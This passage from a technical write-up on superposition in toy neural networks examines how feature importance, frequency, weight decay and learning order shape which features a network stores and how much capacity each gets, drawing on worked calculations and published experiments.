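Take importances 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, two dimensions and $k = 9$, which corresponds to features active on 20% of inputs. Suppose that feature 1 gets a dimension to itself, features 2 and 3 share the other, and the network ignores feature 4. The capacities of features 2 and 3 must add up to 1, so

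$$\frac{1}{6}\left(\frac{8 \times (2+1)}{\lambda} - 4\right) = 1,$$

which gives $\lambda = 2.4$. The guess is consistent, because 4 is above 2.4 and 0.5 is below the lower threshold of 0.6.

| Feature | Importance $v_i$ | Squared length | Capacity | Marginal value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 32 | dedicated |
| 2 | 2 | 1.87 | 7/9 | 11.52 | shared |
| 3 | 1 | 0.53 | 2/9 | 11.52 | shared |
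| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 8 | ignored |

The loss is 7.87, compared with 10 if the network stored only features 1 and 2.

Features 2 and 3 lie on one line, so their capacities differ only because their lengths differ, as in the earlier two-feature example. A measure that ignores length would rank them equally, even though one is twice as important as the other and has three and a half times the capacity.

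Sparsity determines how sharply the allocation differs between features. The next table uses the same importances and changes only how often the features are active.

| Frequency of every feature | Kurtosis $k$ | $C_1$ | $C_2$ | $C_3$ | $C_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% or more | 5 or less | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 9 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 8.6% | 21 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 180 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
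| Limit of extreme sparsity | infinite | 1 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |

When $k \leq 3$, returns do not diminish, and the network stores only the $m$ most important features, whatever the exact importances, as the linear network does. When $k > 3$, features can share a dimension if their importances differ by less than a factor of $(k-1)/2$. The importances of features 2 and 3 differ by a factor of 2, so these features start to share once $k$ exceeds 5. Even in the limit of extreme sparsity, where the network stores every feature, the sharing features have capacities proportional to their importances, so the more important ones still get more.

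The formula also covers the earlier example of 1,000 features in 100 dimensions. If every feature is active on 1% of inputs and 999 of them have importance 1, the capacity of the last feature depends on its importance. Its capacity is 0.1 at importance 1, like that of the others, and 0.21 at importance 2. It gets a dedicated dimension at about 9.2, and the network ignores it below about 0.10. The upper threshold approaches $999/99 \approx 10.1$ as features become sparser, the same ratio we found for a weighted sum of squared overlaps. But the two ratios compare different quantities. Ignoring a feature in this model raises the loss by $(k-1)v_i^2$, so the increase is a hundred times as large for a feature whose coefficient is ten times as large.

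### Blocks, lengths and angles

Scherlis and colleagues proved that vectors exist to achieve any allocation of capacities between 0 and 1 that adds up to $m$. They also proved that a network can use the full budget only by splitting its stored features into perpendicular blocks with a tight frame inside each, the arrangement described earlier. Within a block of $d$ dimensions, $WW^\top = \lambda I$ for some constant $\lambda$, the capacities add up to $d$, and each capacity is $|W_i|^2/\lambda$.

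In the worked example, feature 1 is a block by itself and features 2 and 3 form another. The constant $\lambda$ can differ between blocks, so a longer vector means more capacity only when comparing features in the same block. Using length to rank features by capacity across a whole network can give the wrong order.

In the quadratic model, angles as well as lengths can favour important features, but only where features share a block of two or more dimensions. For example, with two dimensions, $k = 9$ and three features of importance 1.7, 1.4 and 1.4, all three features share the block, with capacities 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. The condition on $WW^\top$ fixes the angles between them. The line of the most important feature lies about 66 degrees from each of the other two, which are only 48 degrees apart. If we rescale all vectors to length one, the summed squared overlap is 0.33 for the most important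 feature and 0.61 for each of the others.

Block size limits how closely capacity can follow importance. One large block can divide its dimensions among features in any proportions, but a network of many small blocks has to give each block a whole number of dimensions. For example, two features that share an axis always split exactly one dimension between them, however important they are relative to the network's other features.

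Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, reach the same block structure by studying the eigenvectors of $WW^\top$, which do not change when we relabel the features. Their proof compares each capacity with the leverage score

$$\ell_i = W_i^\top (WW^\top)^{-1} W_i .$$

This version uses the vectors at their actual lengths. Capacity never exceeds leverage, and the leverage scores add up to $m$ if the vectors span the space. So if the capacities also add up to $m$, each capacity must equal its leverage, which happens only when $W_i$ is an eigenvector of $WW^\top$. Features that share an eigenvalue form a tight frame, and these frames are the blocks.

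The proof also gives bounds for networks whose total capacity is close to the maximum. If the capacities in a 100-dimensional network add up to 98, features whose capacity is at least 20% below their leverage can account for at most 10% of the total leverage. In 3,200 toy networks with equally important features, Ivanov and colleagues found total capacity close to $m$. This is weaker evidence of learned structure than it may seem, because 1,000 random unit vectors in 100 dimensions have a total capacity of about 91.

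None of these results about blocks involves importance, so any ordering has to come from the loss.

### Where the assumptions matter

The formulas for both the linear and the quadratic network assume that features are independent, or at least uncorrelated. If two features tend to be active together, activity in one carries information about the other, and some of what we counted as interference becomes useful signal. The loss from their overlap is then no longer simply $I_i + I_j$ times the squared overlap.

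Features with a nonzero average can cause a similar problem. Shi and colleagues describe a calculation by Tom McGrath for two features in one dimension, with a ReLU and no offset. When both features are important and often active, the lowest-loss vectors can both be close to $1/\sqrt2$, so that the network stores roughly their sum. For example, suppose that both features are always active, with values uniform between 0 and 1 and loss weights 4 and 1. Storing the sum gives a loss of about 0.21, while giving the whole dimension to the more important feature gives a loss of 0.33. An offset would lower the loss of 0.33 to 0.08, because the network could output the dropped feature's average.

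The quadratic model also gives every feature the same kurtosis, so we cannot use it directly to predict what happens when some features are rarer than others. If we make one feature rarer but keep its variance at one, its active values must be larger, and a version of the formula that allows each feature its own kurtosis gives it more capacity. If we instead keep its active values the same size, its variance falls, and so does its contribution to the target. Researchers who vary frequency in an experiment therefore have to specify what they hold constant.

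Capacity predicts the loss less well when the network has a ReLU. Two vectors of equal length on one axis have capacity ½ each, whether they point in the same direction or in opposite directions. A ReLU can separate the two features if their vectors are opposite, but no readout can if the vectors are identical. The theory handles this by choosing the best vectors for each set of capacities, but a small change in capacity may then require a completely different arrangement. The loss need not fall smoothly, or at all, as a feature gains capacity, but the argument for equal marginal values assumes that it falls smoothly. In toy ReLU networks, features often stay close to a capacity of ½ over a wide range of importances, whereas the quadratic model predicts that capacity changes steadily with importance.

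These results all describe the lowest-loss solution, which gradient descent may not reach. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, McGrath points out that far fewer starting points may lead to the global minimum than to worse local minima. The swap argument therefore doesn't guarantee what training will produce, because a network can settle in a local minimum where swapping two features would lower the loss but every small step towards the swap would raise it.

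## Do trained toy networks show the ordering?

Gradient descent does produce an importance ordering in small networks when the loss weights are unequal enough. The claim goes back to the experiment of Elhage and colleagues with 20 equally frequent features, five dimensions and loss weights of $0.7^i$. Their networks read each feature back as

$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i \cdot h + b_i),$$

where $b_i$ is an adjustable offset. An error on the first feature counted almost 900 times as much as an error on the last.

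When all features were active on every input, the network stored the five most important ones at right angles and dropped the other fifteen, just as a linear network does. A random choice of five features would be the top five only once in 15,504 tries, so even a single run is good evidence that the importance weights affected which features the network stored.

When features were sparser, the network stored more than five of them. The extra features shared dimensions in opposite pairs. The less important stored features began sharing first, and the most important last. At the highest sparsity, every feature overlapped with others, and some overlaps were positive. Elhage and colleagues saw essentially the same sequence with 80 features, 20 dimensions and weights of $0.9^i$.

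We can calculate why sharing spreads upwards. Suppose that a network uses only dedicated dimensions and opposite pairs of full-length vectors, and that active features are uniform between 0 and 1. To store feature 6, the network has to pair it with feature 5. This removes a loss of $I_6(p/3 - p^2/4)$, the loss from always guessing feature 6's average, and adds $p^2(I_5+I_6)/6$ for the inputs on which both are active. The exchange lowers the loss if

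$$p < \frac{4}{5 + 2\,I_5/I_6}.$$

To also store feature 7, the network has to take away feature 4's dedicated dimension, and so on up the list. Each step adds a less important feature than the last and disturbs a more important one, so it is worthwhile only when features are sparser.

| Feature gained | Feature that loses its own dimension | Ratio of their weights | Frequency below which this lowers the loss |
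|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 1.4 | 51% |
| 7 | 4 | 2.9 | 37% |
| 8 | 3 | 5.9 | 24% |
| 9 | 2 | 12.1 | 14% |
| 10 | 1 | 24.8 | 7% |

Trained networks can also use other lengths and shapes, so they may not match these numbers exactly. In the table, once the features are active on less than 7% of inputs, all ten stored features have capacity ½, and the most important is no cleaner than the tenth. Importance still determines which features the network stores, but not how much capacity each one gets. In the quadratic model of the previous section, however, capacity stays proportional to importance among sharing features, no matter how sparse they are.

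A smaller example from Elhage and colleagues suggests the same thing. Given five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features when the features were dense. When each feature was active on 20% of inputs, it stored the four most important in opposite pairs, and at 10% it stored all five in a pentagon. A regular pentagon gives every feature a capacity of ⅖, so any remaining effect of importance must come from irregularities in the pentagon.

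Groups at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated the basic experiments in comments published with the paper. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained a network with 32 features, eight dimensions and weights of $0.9^i$, with each feature active on 5% of inputs. The network dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22 well. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reused the network with 20 features and five dimensions for 100 runs at different sparsities, but it was testing a measure of how many features a network stores in total. That measure does not show which features are cleanest.

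The same progression appears in individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, which encourages features to align with neurons. These networks had ten features, five neurons and importance weights of $0.75^i$. With features active on 20% to 50% of inputs, the three most important features each had a dedicated neuron, and the next three shared the other two neurons. The number of dedicated neurons fell to two at 15%, one at 12% and none at 8%. At 4% and below, each feature used a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if every feature has a different pair, each shares a neuron with six others, regardless of importance. These results come from the best of 1,000 networks at each sparsity level, so they are evidence about the lowest-loss solution, not the typical result of training.

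### Dropping, sharing or dedicating a dimension

Elhage and colleagues isolated the effect of importance by reducing the problem to two features and one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance weight at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied how often the features were active. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The resulting phase diagram, which maps conditions to arrangements, has three regions. In one, the network drops the second feature. In another, it stores both in opposite directions. In the third, it drops the first feature and uses the whole dimension for the second.

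The formula above also gives approximate boundaries for these regions. The second feature shares the dimension if its weight lies between

$$\frac{2p}{4-5p} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{4-5p}{2p}.$$

For features active on half of all inputs, this range is narrow, from 0.67 to 1.5. At 20% it runs from 0.13 to 7.5, and at 10% from 0.06 to 17.5, which covers everything the experiment tested. Above about 57%, sharing never helps, and the network keeps only the more important feature.

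This is close to the swap test described at the start. When the second feature's weight rises from well below 1 to well above 1, the two features swap places, even though the data stay the same. A fixed packing geometry or luck wouldn't produce that swap, so the result supports the idea that the loss causes the ordering.

But the effect can be coarse. In the diagram, at a frequency of 10%, one feature can have ten times the weight of the other and still have the same capacity, ½. The effect is slightly less coarse in Tom McGrath's exact solution for networks without an offset, published with Elhage and colleagues' paper. There, the best vector lengths can be unequal, and they change smoothly with sparsity in part of the diagram. This matters less for very sparse features, because nearly all inputs with any activity then have only one active feature, and the network reconstructs those perfectly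 if both vectors have length 1. Redwood Research found that the diagrams look quite different with other activation functions.

Elhage and colleagues also fitted three features into two dimensions, giving two of them an importance weight of 1 and varying the third. As the previous section showed, the most important of three such features should have its own axis. So if the features are sparse enough that sharing an axis lowers the loss, the third feature's capacity in the lowest-loss arrangement jumps from ½ to 1 as its weight passes 1. Even where capacity ranks features correctly, then, it is a poor guide to how much their importance differs.

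### One rarer feature in a pentagon

The experiments so far set importance through loss weights. Elhage and colleagues also varied frequency, using five equally weighted features in two dimensions. When every feature was active on 5% of inputs, the vectors formed a regular pentagon. They then changed the frequency of one feature. The other vectors gradually moved away from its vector as it became more frequent, giving it more room, and towards it as it became rarer.

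This continued until the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, or active on roughly 2% of inputs. The best arrangement then changed abruptly: the rare feature's vector shrank to zero and the other four formed two opposite pairs, which raised each one's capacity from about ⅖ to ½. The experiment therefore produced both a graded ordering and a cut-off.

The break is where the loss curves of the two arrangements cross. Individual training runs often ended in the worse arrangement on either side of it, so Elhage and colleagues had to train each network several times and keep the one with the lowest loss. Someone who trained a single network near the break could easily be wrong about whether the best solution represents a rare feature.

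### Rare features and low-weight features

A feature can be unimportant because it is rare or because its errors have little weight. To see whether the difference matters, consider two features in one dimension, where the first has weight 1 and is active on 10% of inputs. We can make the second a hundred times less important than the first by reducing either its weight or its frequency.

| Second feature | Loss if the network drops it | Loss if it shares the dimension | Better choice |
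|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.01, active on 10% of inputs | 0.00031 | 0.00168 | drop |
| Weight 1, active on 0.1% of inputs | 0.00033 | 0.00003 | share |

Dropping the feature causes almost the same loss in both cases, but it is best to store the feature when it is rare and drop it when it has a low weight, because lowering a feature's frequency makes it interfere less often and lowering its weight does not. When two features are stored in opposite directions, the benefit of storing one and the interference it causes both shrink in proportion to its frequency, so it never becomes too rare to be worth storing.

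The pentagon lost its rare feature because of positive overlaps between features. Two dimensions can hold at most four vectors without positive overlaps, so adding a fifth feature forces some. A positive overlap makes the readout of the rare feature respond whenever a common neighbour is active. The loss from these false responses depends on how often the neighbour is active, while the benefit of storing the rare feature depends on how often that feature is active. If the feature is rare enough, the false responses add more loss than storing it removes.

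Networks with many more features than dimensions cannot avoid positive overlaps, so we should expect them to drop both rare features and features with low loss weights. The cut-offs for frequency and loss weight may still differ, so an experiment on one cannot simply replace an experiment on the other. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) controls a feature's frequency and its importance to the target separately, so its set-up would allow a direct comparison.

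A third kind of importance changes from one input to the next. Imagine that a feature for currency symbols matters only in financial news and a feature for quotation marks matters only in fiction, although both are equally common in the two kinds of text. Since they never matter at the same time, it seems that they could share a direction at no cost. But suppose the kind of text, $c$, is independent of the feature values and the network cannot detect it. Then the expected loss on feature $i$ is

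$$\mathbb{E}\big[I_i(c)\,(x_i - x'_i)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[I_i(c)\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[(x_i - x'_i)^2\big].$$

Only the average weight appears on the right, so switching importance on and off can't change the lowest-loss geometry. For example, say each feature has weight 2 in its own kind of text and 0 in the other, the two kinds are equally common, and each feature is active on 10% of inputs. Storing the features as an opposite pair then gives a loss of 0.0033, the same as with fixed weights of 1. The quotation mark still corrupts the currency symbol's readout in financial news, whether or not quotation marks matter there.

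The result would be different if quotation marks occurred only in fiction and currency symbols only in news. The two features would then never be active together, and an opposite pair would store both without error. So the geometry depends on how much errors count on average and on when features are active, not on whether two features matter at the same time. A language model can often infer the kind of text from its input, so the assumption that $c$ is hidden may fail. It could then represent "quotation mark in fiction" as a separate feature.

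### Thousands of features with unequal frequencies

Most of these networks are so small that a few geometric shapes can determine the result. Liu and colleagues studied larger networks, with features that had equal loss weights but unequal frequencies. One set of networks had 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions. Frequencies fell as $p_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ ranging from 0, where all features are equally common, to 2. Another set had 10,240 features and between eight and 1,024 dimensions, with frequencies that fell as a power law, exponentially or linearly. In both sets, each input had one active feature on average, except in experiments that varied this number.

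They also changed the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights during training. Ordinary weight decay shrinks every vector slightly at each step. Liu and colleagues controlled its strength with a number $\gamma$ and added a negative setting that pulls every vector towards length 1 instead:

$$W_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} W_i - \eta\gamma W_i & \text{if } \gamma \geq 0,\\[2pt] W_i + \eta|\gamma|\left(\dfrac{1}{|W_i|}-1\right)W_i & \text{if } \gamma < 0, \end{cases}$$

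where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The usual update from the reconstruction error comes on top of this.

The weight decay $\gamma$ determined whether superposition was weak or strong over the whole range of $\alpha$. Enough positive decay gave weak superposition, in which vectors had lengths near either 1 or 0, and about as many were near 1 as there were dimensions. The stored features were mostly the most frequent ones, though some less frequent features were stored in place of more frequent ones. With negative decay, the same data gave strong superposition, in which every feature had a vector of length close to 1.

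In strong superposition the vector lengths still fell into two groups, one slightly above 1 and one slightly below. More frequent features were more likely to be in the longer group, which contained about $m^2/2$ features, or all $n$ if $n$ was smaller. For 39 dimensions this is about 760 of the 1,000 features, far more than could be orthogonal. Within the longer group, the mean squared overlap was close to the Welch bound. The shorter vectors, which mostly belonged to rare features, overlapped more. Their mean squared overlap was above $1/m$ in every network, and in some it was near 1 and barely fell as the network became wider.

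Random directions also come close to the Welch bound on average (0.0256 against 0.0244 for 760 vectors in 39 dimensions), so the frequent features are not much better separated from each other, on average, than random vectors. In most of the networks, however, overlaps within the longer group varied much less than those of random vectors, which suggests that training had arranged these directions. The clearer departure from chance is that the rare features are much worse separated than random directions, which would give them an average of $1/m$ too.

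Another strength of this comparison is that negative decay holds all lengths near 1, so the difference in overlap has to come mainly from the features' directions. Because overlap is symmetric, the large overlaps of rare features also have to be mostly with other rare features, or the frequent features would show them too. Liu and colleagues describe the rare features as squeezed into a small region of the space. One weakness is that they grouped features by length after training, not by frequency, so the difference between the groups measures the effect of frequency only indirectly.

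### A cut-off or a gradual decline

Liu and colleagues themselves call the two-group picture oversimplified and think the space a feature occupies probably shrinks continuously as its frequency falls. As $\alpha$ increased, overlaps within the longer group became more varied, and for steep frequency distributions they could vary more than those of random vectors. The researchers interpret this as a sign that more frequent features have more space within the group, not as a return to randomness.

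A further experiment supports them. The researchers retrained the networks with 50 to 150 dimensions, so that $m^2/2$ always exceeded the number of features, 1,000. On the two-group account, all the features could then belong to the well-separated group, and the loss should fall as $1/m$. It did so approximately when $\alpha$ was below 1.5, but fell somewhat faster for steeper distributions. This would make sense if the most frequent features, which contribute most to the loss, have overlaps that shrink faster than average as the network widens.

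Guo and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained networks with 10,000 features and no weight decay, positive or negative. In networks wide enough to store every feature, the leverage score rose with frequency. The exponent $\alpha$ was only 0.2, which makes the most frequent feature about five times as common as the average one. One of these networks had 1,000 dimensions, so $m^2/2$ was 500,000, fifty times the number of features, and the ordering was still graded. Their theory correctly predicted that the leverage score would rise with frequency but overestimated how much.

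Guo and colleagues also show that a gap between long and short feature vectors isn't enough to show an importance ordering; we also need to check which features are on each side. When all 10,000 features were equally frequent and 50 were active on average, narrow networks stored some features and dropped others that were just as important. Networks with 350 or more dimensions stored all of them. When frequencies were unequal, networks were more likely to store the more frequent features. When the frequencies fell steeply, with $\alpha = 2$, the gap disappeared and vector length varied continuously across features, even in narrow networks.

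### What weight decay changes

The results of Liu and colleagues mean that the data and the reconstruction error do not settle the form of the ordering. With the same frequencies and the same number of dimensions, one setting of the optimiser gives a sharp cut-off and another gives a gradual decline. A simple calculation shows that weight decay can create a cut-off even without any crowding. Suppose that a feature has a space to itself and its vector has length $\ell$. Its expected loss is $a\,p_i(1-\ell^2)^2$, where $a$ is the mean squared value of the feature when active. If training follows the slope of this loss and weight decay adds a pull of $\gamma\ell$ towards zero, the two balance at

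$$\ell^2 = 1 - \frac{\gamma}{4a\,p_i},$$

provided that the right-hand side is positive. Otherwise the vector shrinks to nothing. With $a = 4/3$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a feature active on 1% of inputs settles at a squared length of 0.81, while one active on 0.1% disappears. The rare feature has no neighbours that could interfere with it. It disappears because its reconstruction error is too infrequent to counteract the decay.

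Liu and colleagues used an optimiser that rescales the updates, so these particular numbers do not apply to their networks. But they did find that very strong decay could leave fewer stored features than dimensions, which crowding can't explain. They also found that, at equal width, networks with stronger superposition had lower loss. So for these data the sharp ordering, with a few clean features and the rest missing, was not the arrangement that the reconstruction error favours. Guo and colleagues' estimate agrees. For 1,000 equally frequent features with one active on average, it puts the width at which a network should start to store everything near seven dimensions, fewer than any of Liu and colleagues' networks of that size had. (The estimate assumes many active features, so it is only a rough guide here.)

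Frequent features had the advantage with positive, negative and zero weight decay, so the optimiser probably doesn't create the whole ordering. It seems to affect mainly whether the advantage appears in which features survive or in how much space each one has. A sharp cut-off in a network trained with weight decay may therefore come from the decay rather than from a shortage of dimensions.

Length remains the most confusing measure, because it rose with frequency in Liu and colleagues' strongly superposed networks and fell in Guo and colleagues'. The pull towards length 1 may be one reason, but the two sets of networks also differed in how crowded they were and how many features were active at once. Until someone varies these factors separately, a longer vector is not good evidence of a cleaner feature, and comparing directions is safer.

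## Does the order in which features are learned leave a lasting mark?

The frequent features in the previous section's toy networks had more room by the end of training. This could be because giving them more room lowered the loss, or because the networks learned them first and they kept the room they gained early. The result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Networks learn frequent features first

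Start with a network that has a separate dimension for every feature, so that nothing overlaps. Its task is to multiply each feature value $x_i$ by a target coefficient $a_i$, using one adjustable weight $s_i$ per feature. Let $\lambda_i$ be the average of $x_i^2$ over all inputs, which is proportional to frequency if features have similar sizes when active. The loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i\,(s_i - a_i)^2 .$$

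Gradient descent moves each weight down the slope of this loss. With learning rate $\eta$ and weights that start at zero,

$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = \eta\lambda_i\,(a_i - s_i), \qquad s_i(t) = a_i\left(1 - e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\right).$$

*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* uses this solution as its baseline. Each weight takes a time of $1/(\eta\lambda_i)$ to move 63% of the way to its target, so if $\lambda_i$ is proportional to $i^{-1.1}$, feature 100 takes $100^{1.1} \approx 158$ times as long as feature 1.

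The target coefficient has no effect on this time, so a feature with a tenth of the coefficient reaches 63% of its target just as quickly. A loss weight would multiply $\lambda_i$, though, and speed up learning. The weights for features 1 and 100 start moving at the same time, but when feature 1 reaches 63% of its target, feature 100 has reached only 0.6% of its own.

With enough width and time, every $s_i$ reaches $a_i$, so this ordering is temporary. It can still mislead someone who examines a network too early. If we stopped training after 200 times as long as feature 1 takes, the network would have learned 72% of feature 100 and 10% of feature 1,000, although it has room for both.

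Networks with more than one layer of weights learn features in more distinct steps. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed that networks with several layers and no nonlinearity learn separate patterns linking inputs to outputs, called modes, at different rates, with the stronger modes first.

Something similar happens in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, which use the same vector to write a feature and to read it back. If a feature has a space to itself, its loss is $\lambda_i(1-|W_i|^2)^2$, and gradient descent gives

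$$\frac{d|W_i|^2}{dt} = 8\eta\lambda_i\,|W_i|^2\left(1-|W_i|^2\right).$$

A short vector grows slowly because its growth rate depends on its length. Suppose two features start at a squared length of 0.001 and one is twice as frequent as the other. When the more frequent one reaches 0.5, the other has reached only 0.03. In the network with separate weights, the less frequent feature would be at 29% of its target when the other was at 50%. The toy network therefore tends to learn features one after another, so the early ones can take up space before the later ones have grown much.

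### When a late feature can displace an early one

To see whether a head start lasts, consider two features that share one dimension. If at most one of them is active at a time, both are equally frequent and the readout has a ReLU but no offset, the loss is proportional to

$$L = I_1(1-W_1^2)^2 + I_2(1-W_2^2)^2 + (I_1+I_2)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1W_2)^2 .$$

A linear network has the same loss without the ReLU. Suppose we train the linear network on feature 2 alone until $W_2 = 1$, then introduce feature 1 with $W_1 = 0.01$. While $W_1$ is small, it changes at a rate proportional to $2(I_1 - I_2)W_1$. If feature 1 is more important ($I_1 > I_2$), $W_1$ grows until feature 1 replaces feature 2, and if it is less important, $W_1$ shrinks back to zero. The final arrangement therefore depends on the features' importance, not on which one was learned first.

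But the takeover can be slow. With weights of 1.01 and 1, $W_1$ initially grows 300 times more slowly than with weights of 4 and 1. A feature's head start over another of similar importance could therefore last through a whole training run. If the weights are exactly equal, the head start never disappears.

With a ReLU, the result also depends on the starting signs. If $W_1$ starts at $-0.01$, the two features don't interfere, and both end up at full length. If it starts at $+0.01$, the ReLU has no effect and the more important feature displaces the other, as in the linear network. Storing both features in opposite directions would give a lower loss, but the less important feature then stays lost unless an unusually large training step carries its weight across zero. So the starting point has a lasting effect only on the less important feature, since the more important one reaches full length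 either way.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, derived a similar displacement rule for a linear network that learns many tasks at once. They define a feature's utility as its task's frequency multiplied by how much the feature contributes to that task's target. As in the linear network discussed earlier, the best solution keeps only the top $m$ features, here ranked by utility. A new feature can permanently displace a stored one only if its utility exceeds the lowest utility among the stored features.

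One experiment tested this with 32 regression tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Wider networks did better mainly on the rare tasks, and training for ten times as long did not lower the loss further. In a network that is too narrow, the features that would have been learned last are never stored, so the order of learning leaves a permanent split between stored and missing features. But that split also minimises the loss, so the order of learning isn't needed to explain it.

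In another experiment, they isolated the effect of timing by withholding a rare task for a number of steps and then supplying all the missed examples in one batch, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each of these batches but lost it while training on the common tasks. Wide networks kept enough of it to build on at the next batch. Longer gaps reduced how much of the task networks retained at the end of training at every width, but the drop was much steeper in narrow networks.

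Huang and colleagues found a related effect when they added an artificial task, comparing pairs of tokens, to the training of OLMo language models. Loss on the task was higher when the examples came in larger batches at longer intervals, up to 100 training steps apart, even though the total number of examples did not change. The course of training can therefore affect what a network retains even when frequency is fixed. In narrow networks, though, early learning leaves too little of a mark because later updates erase it.

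### Learning through a fixed random embedding

*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* seems to contradict this account. In its experiments, networks with too few dimensions learned all their features at about the same speed, regardless of importance. The networks had 1,024 features and, in the main comparisons, 128, 256 or 512 dimensions. Each feature had a random direction of length one, which stayed fixed throughout training. Training adjusted only a matrix $B$ between the embedding and the readout and an offset for each output:

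$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^\top B W x + b\right).$$

The feature frequencies followed a power law, with one active feature per input on average. For comparison, the researchers also trained a wide network with one dimension per feature. At time 1,000 (the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps), the wide network had learned only about 400 of the 1,024 features. In the narrow network, the errors on individual features stayed close to each other as they fell.

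The narrow network's total loss fell roughly as $1/t$ in the middle of training, whatever the frequencies and target coefficients. With frequencies proportional to $i^{-1.1}$ and equal coefficients, the wide network's loss should in theory fall only as $t^{-0.09}$. At these rates, halving the loss requires multiplying the training time by 2 for the narrow network and by about 2,000 for the wide one. The narrow network loses this advantage by the end of training because interference keeps its loss above zero, while the wide network can eventually learn everything.

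A shared solution helps to explain why the features improve together. When all target coefficients are equal, setting $B$ to the identity matrix gives each output its own feature plus interference. Training on common features moves $B$ towards a matrix that also works for rare ones. In the wide network, each feature depends on its own diagonal entry of $B$, so training on common features doesn't improve the rare ones.

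*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* attributes the parallel learning to the random embedding, which mixes common and rare features in every dimension. But mixing alone isn't enough. If we replaced the wide network's embedding with a random rotation of all 1,024 dimensions, every dimension would contain a mixture of features, yet gradient descent starting from zero would learn them in the same order as before, because a rotation only changes the coordinates of the gradient. The overlaps, the ReLU or the offsets must also contribute.

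The paper's linear calculation gives some intuition for how overlap can make learning speeds equal. When random directions greatly outnumber dimensions, $WW^\top$ is close to $(n/m)I$, and the entries of $B$ all approach their final values at about the same rate. The calculation doesn't explain the $1/t$ decline, which appeared only with the ReLU and offsets.

These results are not a controlled test of whether learning order affects feature directions. The wide comparison network had no ReLU and no offsets, so it differed from the narrow one in more than its number of dimensions. More importantly, the narrow network's embedding was fixed at its random starting values, so frequent features could not move away from their neighbours however early the network learned them.

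An appendix describes a more relevant experiment in which training also adjusted the embedding and the readout. With 128, 256 and 512 dimensions, the loss fell with exponents of 1.08, 0.99 and 0.99, about the same as with fixed embeddings. Learning the embeddings lowered the loss by an amount of order 0.001, compared with a total of order 0.01. The appendix doesn't give losses for individual features, so this improvement could be spread over all 1,024 features or come mostly from the frequent ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether frequent features get better directions first.

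### Jumps, dead ends and leftover overlaps

When a network learns its feature directions, an early advantage can disappear during training. Elhage and colleagues followed the capacities of many equally important, equally frequent features in a toy network. Some capacities jumped suddenly from one value to another, with features swapping places, and the loss dropped at the same moments. In the run they show, all the features ended up in opposite pairs with a capacity of ½, so a feature's rank halfway through training had no effect on its final capacity. They suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger networks consist of many small jumps like these.

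The network gets stuck in other arrangements. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied six identical features in two dimensions, with exactly one feature active on each input. They found that training paused at regular polygons, where the slope of the loss is zero, and sometimes moved from one polygon to another with a lower loss. Three of these arrangements show how a feature can be left out.

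| Arrangement | Treatment of the sixth feature | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | always read as zero | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon with a positive offset | always read as its average | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | stored like the others | 0.0482 |

Some runs moved from a square to a pentagon and then to the pentagon with a positive offset. None moved from a pentagon to the hexagon, although the hexagon's loss is 30% lower than the plain pentagon's.

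In the pentagon, the missing feature contributes $\tfrac16 \times \tfrac13 = 0.0556$ to the loss, which leaves about 0.0026 for each of the five stored features. In the hexagon, each feature contributes 0.0080. The stored features therefore have errors about a third as large as in the hexagon, while the missing feature's error is seven times as large. Someone who saw only the finished network might conclude that the sixth feature was unimportant, even though it is identical to the other five.

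The missing feature may receive no training signal. Chen and colleagues calculate that the pentagon's vectors have length 1.17 and offsets of about −0.28. If the sixth feature has the same offset and a vector shorter than about 0.24, activating it can't bring any output above zero, and activating another feature can't make the sixth feature's output positive. Small changes to its vector then don't affect the loss, so further training on the same kind of input doesn't help the network learn it.

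A comparison with Bayesian learning suggests that the difficulty lies in moving from one arrangement to the other. A Bayesian posterior assigns a probability to every setting of the weights, given the training data. Chen and colleagues found that most of this probability moved from pentagons to hexagons as the number of training examples rose from 600 to 700. With less data, the pentagon is more probable because its loss doesn't depend on the exact values of the sixth feature's vector and offset, so many more settings fit the data about equally well. Ordinary training used 1,000 examples, enough to make the hexagon more probable, but still did not get from a pentagon to a hexagon.

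The researchers chose unusual starting points, though. One group of runs began near a square, to make the pauses easier to observe, and another 400 began at samples from a posterior based on 100 examples. They also note that the move to a hexagon may still happen, but very rarely. The experiments show that training can get stuck in an unequal arrangement, but they don't measure how often this happens from ordinary random starting weights.

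Chance also determined which of the equally frequent features Guo and colleagues' narrow networks left out, but according to their theory, these networks reach the lowest loss by leaving some features out.

Overlap can also remain when a network has enough neurons to keep its features apart. Lecomte et al. call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, which studies how single neurons come to respond to several unrelated features. Random starting weights can give two features their strongest connection to the same neuron. Training may then strengthen both connections, especially if it penalizes spreading a feature across many neurons.

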